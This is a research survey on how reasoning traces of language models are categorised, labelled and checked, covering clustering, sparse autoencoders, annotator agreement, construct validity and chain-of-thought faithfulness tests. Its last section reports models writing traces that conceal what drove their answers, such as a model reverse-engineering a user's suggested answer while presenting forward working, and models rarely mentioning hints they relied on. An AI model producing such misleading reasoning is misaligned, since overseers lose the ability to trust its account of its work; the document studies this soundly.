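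Some of the features are real discoveries. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose reasoning training used only programming data, solved 20% of a set of mathematics problems by writing a Python function and working through its steps without running it. Qwen3-8B used code-related reasoning on only 2%, and only to read diagrams given as code in the question. Seed-Coder's use of Python fits the strict definition of a strategy because ordinary algebra could reach the same answers.

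But LOT can raise its accuracy score just as much by noticing that one model checks its format more often, a habit that can accompany any strategy. Finding strategies that two models share doesn't raise the score at all. If both models follow suppositions on half of the marble problems and build chains on the other half, that distinction doesn't help identify which model wrote a trace, so the loop could end without finding it. Chen, Mao and colleagues also warn that if two models differ in several ways, the search can stop after finding any subset of those differences that separates them, so the list may be incomplete.

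They also tested whether the features affect accuracy. A Qwen3 model summarised its own trace on a GPQA question, added or removed steps based on which features were associated with correct answers, and expanded the summary into a full trace again. Accuracy rose by 3.3–5.7% for three of the four small models, and the gain remained when the comparison was with traces expanded from unedited summaries. However, one of the features associated with wrong answers was the inconsistent application of scientific principles. Removing such steps is close to asking the model to correct its mistakes, which could improve accuracy even if the taxonomy doesn't describe distinct ways of reasoning.

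### Clustering how sentences begin

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, used much less of the text. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks and looked at the first three words of each sentence. They kept an opening if it occurred in at least 100 traces and three benchmarks, and if all its words were among the 2,000 most common in the collection. This left 5,464 openings. An embedding model converted them into vectors, and a standard algorithm called K-means sorted the vectors into seven clusters, which the researchers call operators:

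| Operator | Typical openings |
|---|---|
| Initiating | let me think; let me check; let me verify |
| Qualifying | hmm; but the problem |
| Grounding | I need to; the question is |
| Inferring | so the answer; thus final answer |
| Hypothesizing | alternatively perhaps; for example if |
| Backtracking | wait no; wait let me |
| Constraining | we need to; now we need |

A passage's opening determines its operator, which applies until the next recognised opening. In a validation test, three language models read each operator's name, description and 12 typical openings, then sorted 350 held-out passages by operator. They were right 70–76% of the time, compared with 14% expected from guessing.

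The passages begin with the openings that define the clusters, so a judge could get many of them right just by matching "wait" to "wait". Deleting the first three words of each passage before showing it to the judges would make the test harder and more informative.

The clusters also do not always match a sentence's function. "Let me verify" and "let me think" share an operator, although most theory-based codebooks would separate checking from planning. In a labelled trace about the roots of a polynomial, "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2" counts as Qualifying and a sentence beginning "Therefore, the possible integer roots" counts as Hypothesizing, though most readers would say that both draw an inference.

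Lee, Queen and Zou emphasise that all seven operators occur in every model and every benchmark, and they take this to suggest that extended reasoning has a common vocabulary. Their method makes this result likely, because it pools openings from all the models and discards any specific to one or two benchmarks.

Some evidence suggests that the operators capture more than phrasing. A small transformer that received only the sequence of operators, without any words, ranked correct traces above incorrect ones on the same problem about 70% of the time, compared with at most 55% for trace length alone. But the traces for each problem came from 12 models of differing ability, and the operators combined with the wording of the openings identified which model wrote a trace 80% of the time. The transformer may therefore have partly learned to recognise the stronger models. Lee, Queen and Zou acknowledge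 that operator frequencies partly capture model-specific patterns and transfer only to a limited extent.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,294 Backtracking passages from science questions. It judged that 85.4% rechecked a single fact or calculation and only 1.6% replaced the overall approach. If those judgments are roughly right, how often a model writes "wait" is a very poor measure of how often it changes strategy.

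### How many types there are

Clustering algorithms such as K-means need someone to set the number of clusters, and this number can decide whether a type exists at all. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an embedding placed five openings on a line: "let me think" at 0, "let me verify" at 2, "wait let me" at 5, "wait no" at 6 and "alternatively perhaps" at 10. K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters. The best groupings are:

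| Clusters | Groups | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | think, verify / wait let me, wait no, alternatively | 16 |
| 3 | think, verify / wait let me, wait no / alternatively | 2.5 |
| 4 | think / verify / wait let me, wait no / alternatively | 0.5 |

With two clusters, a researcher might report that models either proceed or hesitate. With three, proposing an alternative becomes a separate type, and verification appears only with four. The researcher can't choose the right number by minimizing the distance, because it keeps shrinking until every opening has its own cluster.

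Lee, Queen and Zou tried six to eleven clusters and chose the number that gave the best agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the clustering. Cohen's kappa was 0.693 for seven clusters, 0.648 for nine, 0.611 for eight and 0.604 for six. Seven operators is therefore a good setting for this embedding and this judge, but it is weak evidence that reasoning has seven basic moves, because nine scored fairly close and they did not try fewer than six.

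### Categories from a model's activations

The methods so far group text. A sparse autoencoder instead groups the activations inside the model while it processes that text. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few items in a fixed list of features. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used this version:

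z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc)), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation at one layer, averaged over the tokens of a sentence. The encoder matrix W_enc gives each feature a score, and TopK sets all but the three largest scores to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec holds one direction per feature, and the score-weighted sum of the active directions gives the reconstruction x̂. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂.

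Venhoff and colleagues trained autoencoders on about 430,000 sentences for each of nine reasoning models. They limited each autoencoder to between 5 and 50 features, far fewer than is common for language models, so each feature had to account for a large share of the variation between sentences and could serve as a category. Another language model, o4-mini, then read examples from each category and wrote a title and description.

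They scored each set of categories by averaging three measures, all of which relied on GPT-4.1-mini. Consistency measured how well the model could use a category's description to tell its sentences from others. Completeness was the model's rating of how well sentences fitted their assigned categories, and independence was the share of category pairs whose descriptions it rated as sufficiently different. Scores rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20, and the final sets had 5 to 15.

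These measures test less than their names suggest. Sentences can fit their categories well even if the categories miss an important distinction, so completeness doesn't measure coverage of a model's strategies. Independence compares the written descriptions because the decoder directions, with cosine similarities near 1, were too alike to help in choosing between autoencoders. Across five retrainings of one autoencoder with different random seeds, 93.3% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This result is less reassuring if the features within a single run are nearly parallel, because the threshold is then easy to pass.

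For one model, a person also labeled all 15 categories from the example sentences, without seeing o4-mini's labels. Eight of the person's labels matched o4-mini's exactly, six matched partly, and one did not match. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject matter and o4-mini the type of reasoning. For example, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" where o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues consider o4-mini's labels more insightful, but the person may have been right to label some clusters as topics. Another model's taxonomy includes "Legal Findings and Conclusions", whose top example is a sentence about a buyer suing a seller. This category seems to reflect the legal questions in the data rather than a way of reasoning.

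The steering experiment is a stronger test than any of the ratings. Each reasoning model has a base model, the version that existed before it was trained to write long traces. For each category, Venhoff and colleagues trained a vector to add to the base model's activations, which made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next token. They then had the base model solve new problems. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the autoencoder to identify the active category in the reasoning model and added the matching vector to the base model.

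On one mathematics benchmark, this raised Qwen2.5-32B from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for its reasoning version. Steering closed about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. It closed only 11% for four models trained to imitate a stronger model's traces. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the lower figure could also reflect a weakness in how they trained the vectors. They compare scores between models to partly rule out a difference in the quality of the categories, but this comparison is unreliable because they had rescaled the scores within each model.

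Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning models show that the choice of category matters. The full method closed about 77% of the gap for both models, but choosing a category at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

So the categories pick out directions with different and useful effects. Their titles may not describe those effects, since the vectors were optimised to reproduce tokens, not to produce verification or planning as such. The experiment lacks a control thatground the same token positions by something unrelated, such as topic, trains a vector for each group and measures how much of the gap these vectors close. If they closed nearly as much, the experiment would offer little support for this particular taxonomy.

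In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger autoencoder (2,048 features) on a small reasoning model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems. They support the approach with a theorem that such a network can recover the true directions of behaviour. However, the theorem assumes that activations are sparse sums of such directions, and whether they are is much of what one would want to find out.

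The autoencoder was trained without labels, but the researchers needed labels to name its features. GPT-5 classified steps as reflection, backtracking or neither, and the researchers identified the features most active for each class. The features for reflection and backtracking overlapped considerably. The researchers averaged the features specific to reflection to get a vector for steering the model. On a set of competition problems, the number of reflection steps was 90.5 without steering, 58.6 under the strongest suppression and 166.9 under the strongest amplification. The vector also changed reflection on science and logic questions.

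These are counts, however, and in Zhang and colleagues' worked example, amplifying reflection also made the response longer. They also report that the autoencoder's features cluster by response length. A vector that simply made responses longer would also increase the number of reflection steps, so the share of steps that are reflection would be a better measure.

To look for a behaviour that is hard to define by its wording, the researchers searched for features that reduce the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, concentrating probability on fewer tokens. Adding the resulting "confidence" vector cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question in 30. The search needed no labelled sentences, but the researchers had chosen confidence as its target beforehand, so they did not discover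 an unexpected type of reasoning.

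## Labelling traces and checking the labels

Whether categories come from a theory or a clustering algorithm, someone has to apply them to traces. If two annotators put the same sentence in different categories, a figure such as "12% of the trace is exploration" depends partly on who labelled the trace. Researchers therefore check how often independent annotators agree. High agreement is evidence that a label is reliable, meaning that other annotators would reproduce it, but does not establish that the label is valid, meaning that it measures what its name suggests.

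### From a trace to a set of labels

A careful annotation study has five steps:

1. Researchers cut the traces into units, using a rule that others could apply with the same result.
2. They write decision rules for borderline cases, including what to do when two labels fit or none does, and revise them on a few pilot traces.
3. They hide from the annotators which model wrote each trace and whether its answer was correct.
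4. Two annotators independently label the same sample of new traces, and the researchers calculate their agreement.
5. The annotators discuss their disagreements, or a third person decides, and the researchers keep the original labels on file.

Agreement would be misleadingly high if measured after annotators discuss their labels, or on the pilot traces, because the researchers wrote the rules to fit those traces. Step 3 matters because an annotator who knows that an answer is wrong may read an ordinary pause as confusion, which creates a correlation between confusion labels and wrong answers. Researchers can only partly hide this information, since a trace usually contains its answer and some models have a recognisable style.

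In *STOP*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces into segments as part of a method for training models to reason more briefly. Their program starts a new segment at any sentence that opens with a word such as "however", "alternatively" or "so". Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash then labels each segment as backtracking, verification, exploration, clarification or conclusion. In their prompt, the researchers call these labels "reasoning strategies", although they are step types.

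One person labelled 463 segments from 20 traces and agreed with Gemini on 88.9% of them. Most disagreements were over segments that served two functions, such as exploring an idea and reaching an intermediate conclusion, and both labels were reasonable. Gemini could also give a secondary label, but the comparison covered only primary labels.

The share of a trace labelled as conclusion can depend heavily on how the trace is divided. In an example from the prompt, a model recalls the formula for the area of a circle, sets up an equation, solves it and concludes that the radius is 7, all in a single segment. If the segment is labelled as a conclusion, all of this reasoning counts as one, whereas an annotator who labels its five sentences separately might apply that label only to the last. Smaller units are less likely to serve two functions, but they also remove context that annotators need.

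*TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at line breaks instead. One of its models produced about 95 steps per problem in a competition mathematics set, whereas Xu and colleagues' sample had about 23 segments per trace. Different models and problems may explain part of this gap, but comparing the number of verification steps per trace across the two studies would clearly be a mistake.

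Small differences in labelling can also lead to large disagreements about where to cut a trace. Xu and colleagues used the labels to find the first segment that gives the correct answer, and cut the trace there. Their human annotator and Gemini identified the same first answer in all 50 traces they checked. But a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose the same cut as Gemini on only 40% of 865 traces. Either DeepSeek was much worse at the task or the perfect score made the task look less ambiguous than it is. Training on either model's cuts shortened the output by about 32%, so labels can be useful for this purpose even when annotators disagree.

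### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who guess will still agree some of the time, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two annotators label 200 sentences as Implement or Verify:

| | Annotator B: Implement | Annotator B: Verify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
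| Annotator A: Implement | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Annotator A: Verify | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 170 of 200 sentences, or 85%. Each labels 80% of the sentences Implement and 20% Verify. If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would choose Implement on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of sentences and Verify on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53.

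The problem is mostly with the Verify label. At least one annotator gave it to 55 sentences, but both gave it to only 25. A comparison of how much two models verify would rely on the less reliable of the two labels, which the 85% figure doesn't show.

Kappa also depends on how common the labels are. If the annotators had agreed on 85 Implement and 85 Verify sentences, again with 15 disagreements each way, raw agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.70.

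Other coefficients define chance differently. The Brennan–Prediger kappa assumes that all labels are equally likely, so it gives 0.70 for the original table, where Cohen's kappa gives 0.53. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, used it in a review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two sets of labels. Published checks mix all of these:

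| Study | Who or what agreed | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mondorf and Plank | two people | 300 whole responses | Cohen's kappa 0.98 |
| Xu and colleagues | one person and Gemini-2.5-Flash | 463 segments | 88.9% raw agreement |
| Lee, Queen and Zou | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a clustering | passages | Cohen's kappa 0.693 |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | five runs of GPT-4o-mini | 1,000 steps | Fleiss' kappa 0.780 |
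| Belkhiter and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | the same steps | Cohen's kappa 0.601 |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x22B | the same steps | Cohen's kappa 0.392 |
| Bean and colleagues | pairs of experts | 46 papers | mean Brennan–Prediger kappa 0.524 |

The figures in this table can't be used as a ranking. The 88.9% is only slightly higher than the 85% in the worked example, but if the five labels were about as evenly spread as in another set of traces that Xu and colleagues analysed, chance agreement would be about 23% and kappa about 0.86. The labelled units also differ, and deciding which of a few strategies a short response follows may be easier than assigning one of 13 step types to a fragment.

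The rows also measure different things. The five runs of GPT-4o-mini measure how consistently a model labels, and a model can be consistently wrong. One that labelled every sentence containing "check" as Verification would get a perfect score for consistency. Belkhiter and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict the labels from the text. The classifiers did well with the real labels and failed with shuffled ones. The researchers took this as support for treating the annotations as ground truth. Labels from the "check" rule would pass this test too, probably with a higher score than careful human labels, because the rule is so easy to learn.

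### An audit of a failure taxonomy

The most detailed check concerns labels for how reasoning fails. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, gave twelve models grade-school word problems in eleven languages. A fixed judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, then looked in each transcript for evidence of three failures:

- **Compositional Collapse:** the model notices a required part of the problem, then drops or misapplies it.
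- **Reasoning Drift:** the early steps are correct, but a later one introduces an error that spreads.
- **Format Instability:** the output breaks a required format.

A failure without evidence for any of these counted as Mismodeling.

The judge could find evidence for several categories in one failure, but a program gave each failure a single label. It checked the categories in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and stopped at the first match. Collapse was then the most common failure in all twelve models. But 50.1% of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift. These two are likely to overlap, because a model that drops part of a problem halfway through has also made a late error after correct early steps. When Beesetty checked for Drift before Collapse, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six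 orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

Native speakers of the eleven languages then assessed 179 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts or the name of the category. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether the answer was correct (κ = 0.932). For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also labelled whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. The speaker's and judge's labels were both yes in 38 cases and both no in 34. Only the judge's label was yes in 56 cases, and only the speaker's was in 14. Raw agreement was 50.7%, against 45.7% expected by chance, so kappa was 0.093.

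To test whether the category was too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a second group of native speakers rate the 142 cases. They marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, their agreement with the first group had a kappa of 0.659. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the problem lay with the judge.

More precisely, it lay mostly with the judge's prompt. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the instructions written for people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 cases where both gave a definite answer. The labels it produced under the two prompts agreed with each other at only 0.197. The prompts differed in four ways:

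- The original definition covered parts of the problem that the model had noticed or invented, and the human one only parts it had noticed.
- The original prompt asked for evidence of every failure type, and the human one asked a single yes-or-no question.
- Only the human instructions included an example.
- Only the original prompt told the judge to assess the transcript against the reference answer.

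The experiment can't show which of these mattered. The shared example may also have led both groups of speakers to read the category in the same narrow way, in which case 0.659 is too high for the category in general. Counting the unclear cases as yes lowers the figure to 0.467. These results cover only one category, tested on eight problem templates.

Some of the disagreement came from a faulty benchmark. In a problem about the percentage of puppies with spots, the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted that one owner's 702 puppies were spotted. The translated text supports an answer of 11%, but the reference answer was 89%. The models had mostly solved the problem as translated, but the judge found Collapse in 27 of the 32 transcripts of it, while the two groups of speakers found it in 4 and 8. Over the whole sample, the judge reported Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of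 speakers. Without the round of problems that contained this one, the ratio was 1.17, although kappa was still only 0.180.

### Agreement on the wrong cue

Researchers who can't afford many human annotators often compare one model judge with another. In Beesetty's data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original prompt, agreed with the original judge at a kappa of 0.348 but with either group of speakers at no more than 0.090. A researcher who compared only the two models would have found modest support for labels that people did not reproduce. The shared prompt is the most likely cause, since changing it removed most of the judge's disagreement with people.

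Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If three judges choose between two labels, and each is right 80% of the time with independent errors, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and their perfect agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Models trained on similar text and given the same instructions probably share some errors but not all.

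People can share errors too. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Pita attributes this to both treating negation as a sign of rejection, when in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction.

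Labelling errors can also create apparent differences between groups. In another study that Pita discusses, language models coded interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the nineteen codes, the errors depended on characteristics of the person interviewed, such as whether they were a refugee. Similarly, a judge's errors in labelling reasoning traces could depend on which model wrote the trace, perhaps because "wait" appears more often in one model's traces. Those errors would then look like a difference in how the models reason.

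Pita presents no original data but argues that agreement with human annotators can't establish validity, because a model may reach the right label through a cue that only correlates with the property being labelled. Pita calls such an instrument "theory-naive" and proposes a remedy called grain calibration. Researchers break a theoretical concept into yes-or-no questions, and the model answers each one and quotes the passage that supports its answer. An explicit rule, fitted to human labels, combines the answers. If the rule gives almost no weight to a question that is essential under the theory, something is wrong with the questions or the labels.

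Some questions detect the concept and others distinguish it from its neighbours. For chain construction in the marble problems, they might be:

1. Does the trace derive at least two conditionals from the premises?
2. Does each conditional start where the previous one ended?
3. Does the trace reach its conclusion without supposing that a marble is in the box and deriving plain facts from that?

The label would apply only if all three answers are yes. A judge that relies on the word "if" would apply the chain construction label to the trace "If there is a blue marble, there is a white one. Then there is no red one, so there is no pink one." But that trace has only one conditional, followed by facts that hold under a supposition. The trace "blue requires white, white excludes red, and without red there is no pink" contains no "if", but all three answers are yes.

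This would make labels easier to check, but a model can still answer each small question by a shortcut and then find a passage to quote. Beesetty's judge had to quote evidence for every category, and people still did not reproduce its labels, although the quotations helped explain the disagreement over the puppy problem. Fitting the rule to human labels also builds in any wrong cues the annotators used. Pita leaves a full demonstration of the method to a later paper.

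### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the theoretical property it is named after. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity.

Researchers disagree about what the evidence must show for a measure to be valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) contrasts several accounts. The psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that the property exists and that differences in it cause differences in the measurement. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced the nomological account in 1955, instead define a property by its relations to other properties and to observations. They consider a measure valid if its results show the relations that the theory predicts.

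Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for capabilities of language models because it is unclear what it would mean for something as broad as reasoning to exist inside a model. This makes sense for benchmarks, but a strategy label is a claim about how a model reached its answer, so Borsboom's standard is harder to avoid. If nothing in the computation corresponds to linking conditionals, "chain construction" describes only the text, even if the label correlates well with other measures.

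The correlations are still worth testing, because if a label fails at this stage, researchers can skip the demanding experiments on the model's internals. The tests cover three kinds of validity.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same property. If two annotators label chain construction in the same trace with the same codebook, their agreement only tests reliability. A better test would compare their labels with the output of a program that translates each line into logic and checks whether the conditionals link up. A measure that doesn't use the wording at all, such as the pattern of errors a model makes, would be an even better comparison.

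Discriminant validity means that a measure is distinct from measures of other properties. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) explains why it is needed alongside convergent validity, which is agreement between measures of the same property. If scores on mathematics benchmarks correlated no more strongly with each other than with scores on geography trivia, there would be no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Kearns also warns that a general factor extracted from benchmark scores may mostly reflect model size. Reasoning labels could similarly reflect mostly trace length.

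The chain construction label should therefore correlate more strongly with the links between conditionals than with the trace's length, the number of times "if" occurs, or which model wrote it. If it correlated at 0.6 with the logic program and at 0.8 with the count of "if", its name would be misleading. Some correlation with the problem's wording is acceptable, because people also change strategy when a problem uses "if" instead of "or". The cleanest comparison is between traces of similar length that one model wrote for the same problem.

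A label has predictive validity if it predicts something that wasn't used to assign it. Whether the answer is correct isn't a very good test, because the theory doesn't claim that chains are more accurate than suppositions, and a difficult problem can change both the strategy and the result. The theory does imply that a solver who builds only one of the two chains needed for "either A or B, but not both" should wrongly accept conclusions for which only that chain holds. Researchers could label a model's strategy on some problems, then test on others whether it makes this mistake more often when it builds chains than when it follows suppositions.

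If the prediction fails, either the measure or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben notes this and suggests suspecting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. With strategy labels, the theory deserves at least as much suspicion, because psychologists developed it for people.

### What to report

Readers can judge a set of trace labels only if the researchers report how they made and checked them. A useful annotation report contains:

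- **The units:** the rule for cutting traces, the number and typical length of the units, and whether the main results survive a different rule.
- **The instructions:** the full codebook or prompt, with its examples, its tie-breaks and its options for "unclear" and "none of these".
- **The annotators:** who they were, or which model version and settings did the labelling, and whether they could see the author of a trace, the correct answer or each other's labels. They should also have the whole text. Two of the four disagreements about correct answers in Beesetty's study arose because the reviewers' copies had lost the ending.
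- **The sample:** how the researchers chose the double-coded units, and whether these include the hardest cases. An interim sample of six languages in Beesetty's study showed almost no difference between the judge and people in how often they reported Collapse, because the languages that came back first were those on which the models did best.
- **The agreement:** the full table of labels before any discussion, raw agreement, a named coefficient with a margin of error, and separate results for each label.
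- **A human baseline:** agreement between two people, alongside agreement between people and the model. Without it, a low score can't distinguish a vague category from a bad judge.
- **Overlap:** how often more than one label fits, and how the results change when a different label takes priority.
- **The disagreements:** which tasks, languages or models they come from, and what the researchers found when they read those traces.
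- **Tests of validity:** for any label presented as a strategy, how well length, wording and type of task predict it on their own.

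## Testing whether a trace reflects the computation

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. They drew up an attribution graph, which maps the internal features that influenced the answer and how those features influenced one another. The graph had two main pathways. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked like a memorised addition table and gave the last digit as 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining the two results gives 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

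The model gave this explanation after answering, when asked, and Ericsson and Simon considered such reports weak evidence even in people. The researchers also examined text that the model wrote before answering. In one problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. According to the attribution graph, it had found 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working led to the new one. On a problem the model could solve, involving the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written steps and a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

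The cosine trace reads as forward reasoning, but the model worked backward from the goal, so a strategy label based on the text would be wrong.

Attribution graphs miss some of the computation and take a lot of work for each prompt, so most researchers test traces by changing the prompt or the trace and observing the answer. Many others assume that traces are informative without testing them. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost 25% of recent papers that build chains of thought into a model or dataset also treat them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI the figure was 38% (16 of 42 papers).

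### Disclosure, dependence and procedure

When researchers call a trace faithful, they may mean any of these:

- **Disclosure:** the trace mentions what influenced the answer.
- **Dependence:** the answer depends on what the trace contains.
- **Procedure:** the trace shows the procedure that the model used.

A strategy label is correct only if the claim about procedure is true, and that claim can be false even if the other two are true. Suppose a model solves the marble puzzle by assuming a blue marble and working out what else is in the box, but writes each result as a conditional. "Chain construction" would be the wrong label, even though the trace could mention every premise that mattered and the model could need each line to reach the next.

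### Planted hints

Hint tests measure whether a trace discloses a known influence on the answer. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. They select the cases where the hint changed the answer to B and check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models often justify an answer without mentioning the bias in the prompt that led to it. Yanda Chen and colleagues extended this work to reasoning models in 2025. When those models relied on a hint, the rate at which they acknowledged it was often below 20%. Jia and Mu (2026) cite this result in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* as evidence that written reasoning need not constrain the answer.

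A trace that omits a hint can look sound. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) includes two responses by Llama-3.1-8B to the same algebra problem. Without a hint, the model chose the wrong option, E. With a hint toward the correct option, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. An annotator could label the method in that derivation without seeing any sign that the hint may have influenced the answer. Because random sampling alone can change an answer, proving that influence takes repeated samples with and without the hint, not just one pair of responses.

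The score also depends on how researchers decide whether a trace mentions the hint. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) cites work by Young in which keyword matching gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4% and a language-model judge gave 69.7% on the same data. Some models' rankings were reversed between the two methods.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, without artificially planted hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness about planted hints from the broader faithfulness of unconstrained reasoning. A hint test can undermine a strategy label by exposing a shortcut, but a model that discloses every hint may still misdescribe how it solves problems without hints.

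### Early answers and inserted mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its trace by changing the trace. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and wrote traces averaging four sentences before answering multiple-choice questions. In the early-answering test, they cut off each trace at every sentence boundary, including before the first sentence, and asked for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with no trace as with the full one, it probably didn't need the trace.

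They also inserted mistakes into the traces. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. The researchers replaced 24% with 20% and let the model continue. It clearly used the altered number, because it calculated 6%. That answer was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

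For both tests, they plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the trace came before the cut or mistake, and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. These are five of their eight tasks:

| Task | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
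| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

A model can rely on its traces without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA, the model relied on its traces fairly heavily but was hardly more accurate with them. On HellaSwag, it relied on them somewhat and was less accurate with them.

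Lanham and colleagues also tested two other ways a trace could help. Replacing the trace with a string of dots did not improve accuracy over having no trace, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the trace left accuracy about the same, which is evidence that the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording.

They also found that larger models depended less on their traces for most tasks. This may reflect ability more than honesty, because a model that can answer an easy question without a trace will give the same answer either way. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a follow-up from 2024, examined whether the pattern held outside the single model family that Lanham and colleagues studied. According to Angdembay and colleagues' summary, it concluded that scores for this dependence largely track accuracy.

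Even clear evidence that a model's answer depends on its trace may not identify its strategy. In the marble puzzle, suppose a researcher alters the first deduction so that a blue marble excludes a white one. A model following a supposition would continue, "There is no white marble, so there is a red one, so there is a pink one." A model building a chain would write, "If not white then red, and if red then pink." Both would change their answer from no to yes, so the change shows that the model used the altered line but not which strategy it followed.

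### How difficulty changes the result

Jia and Mu ran a larger test of dependence. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step of each solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error without comment, correct it explicitly or follow it to a wrong answer.

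| Dataset | Accuracy before the change | Ignored | Corrected | Followed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that models' answers depend on their traces on hard tasks but not on easy ones. Part of the difference could come from the type of error, because the original GSM8K errors were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other datasets were misleading statements. But the same five kinds of misleading statement led to wrong answers 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, which is good evidence that difficulty matters.

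They attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to task difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of error. This seems to understate the effect of error type. On a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, but misleading statements did so in at most 24.2%. The 98.8% and 0.8% figures come from a sequential analysis, which can give more credit to whichever factor enters first.

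The counts of ignored and corrected errors also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Under four versions of the instructions, the share of ignored errors ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The count of errors that led to wrong answers did not change across versions, and two human annotators agreed perfectly on which cases belonged in that group.

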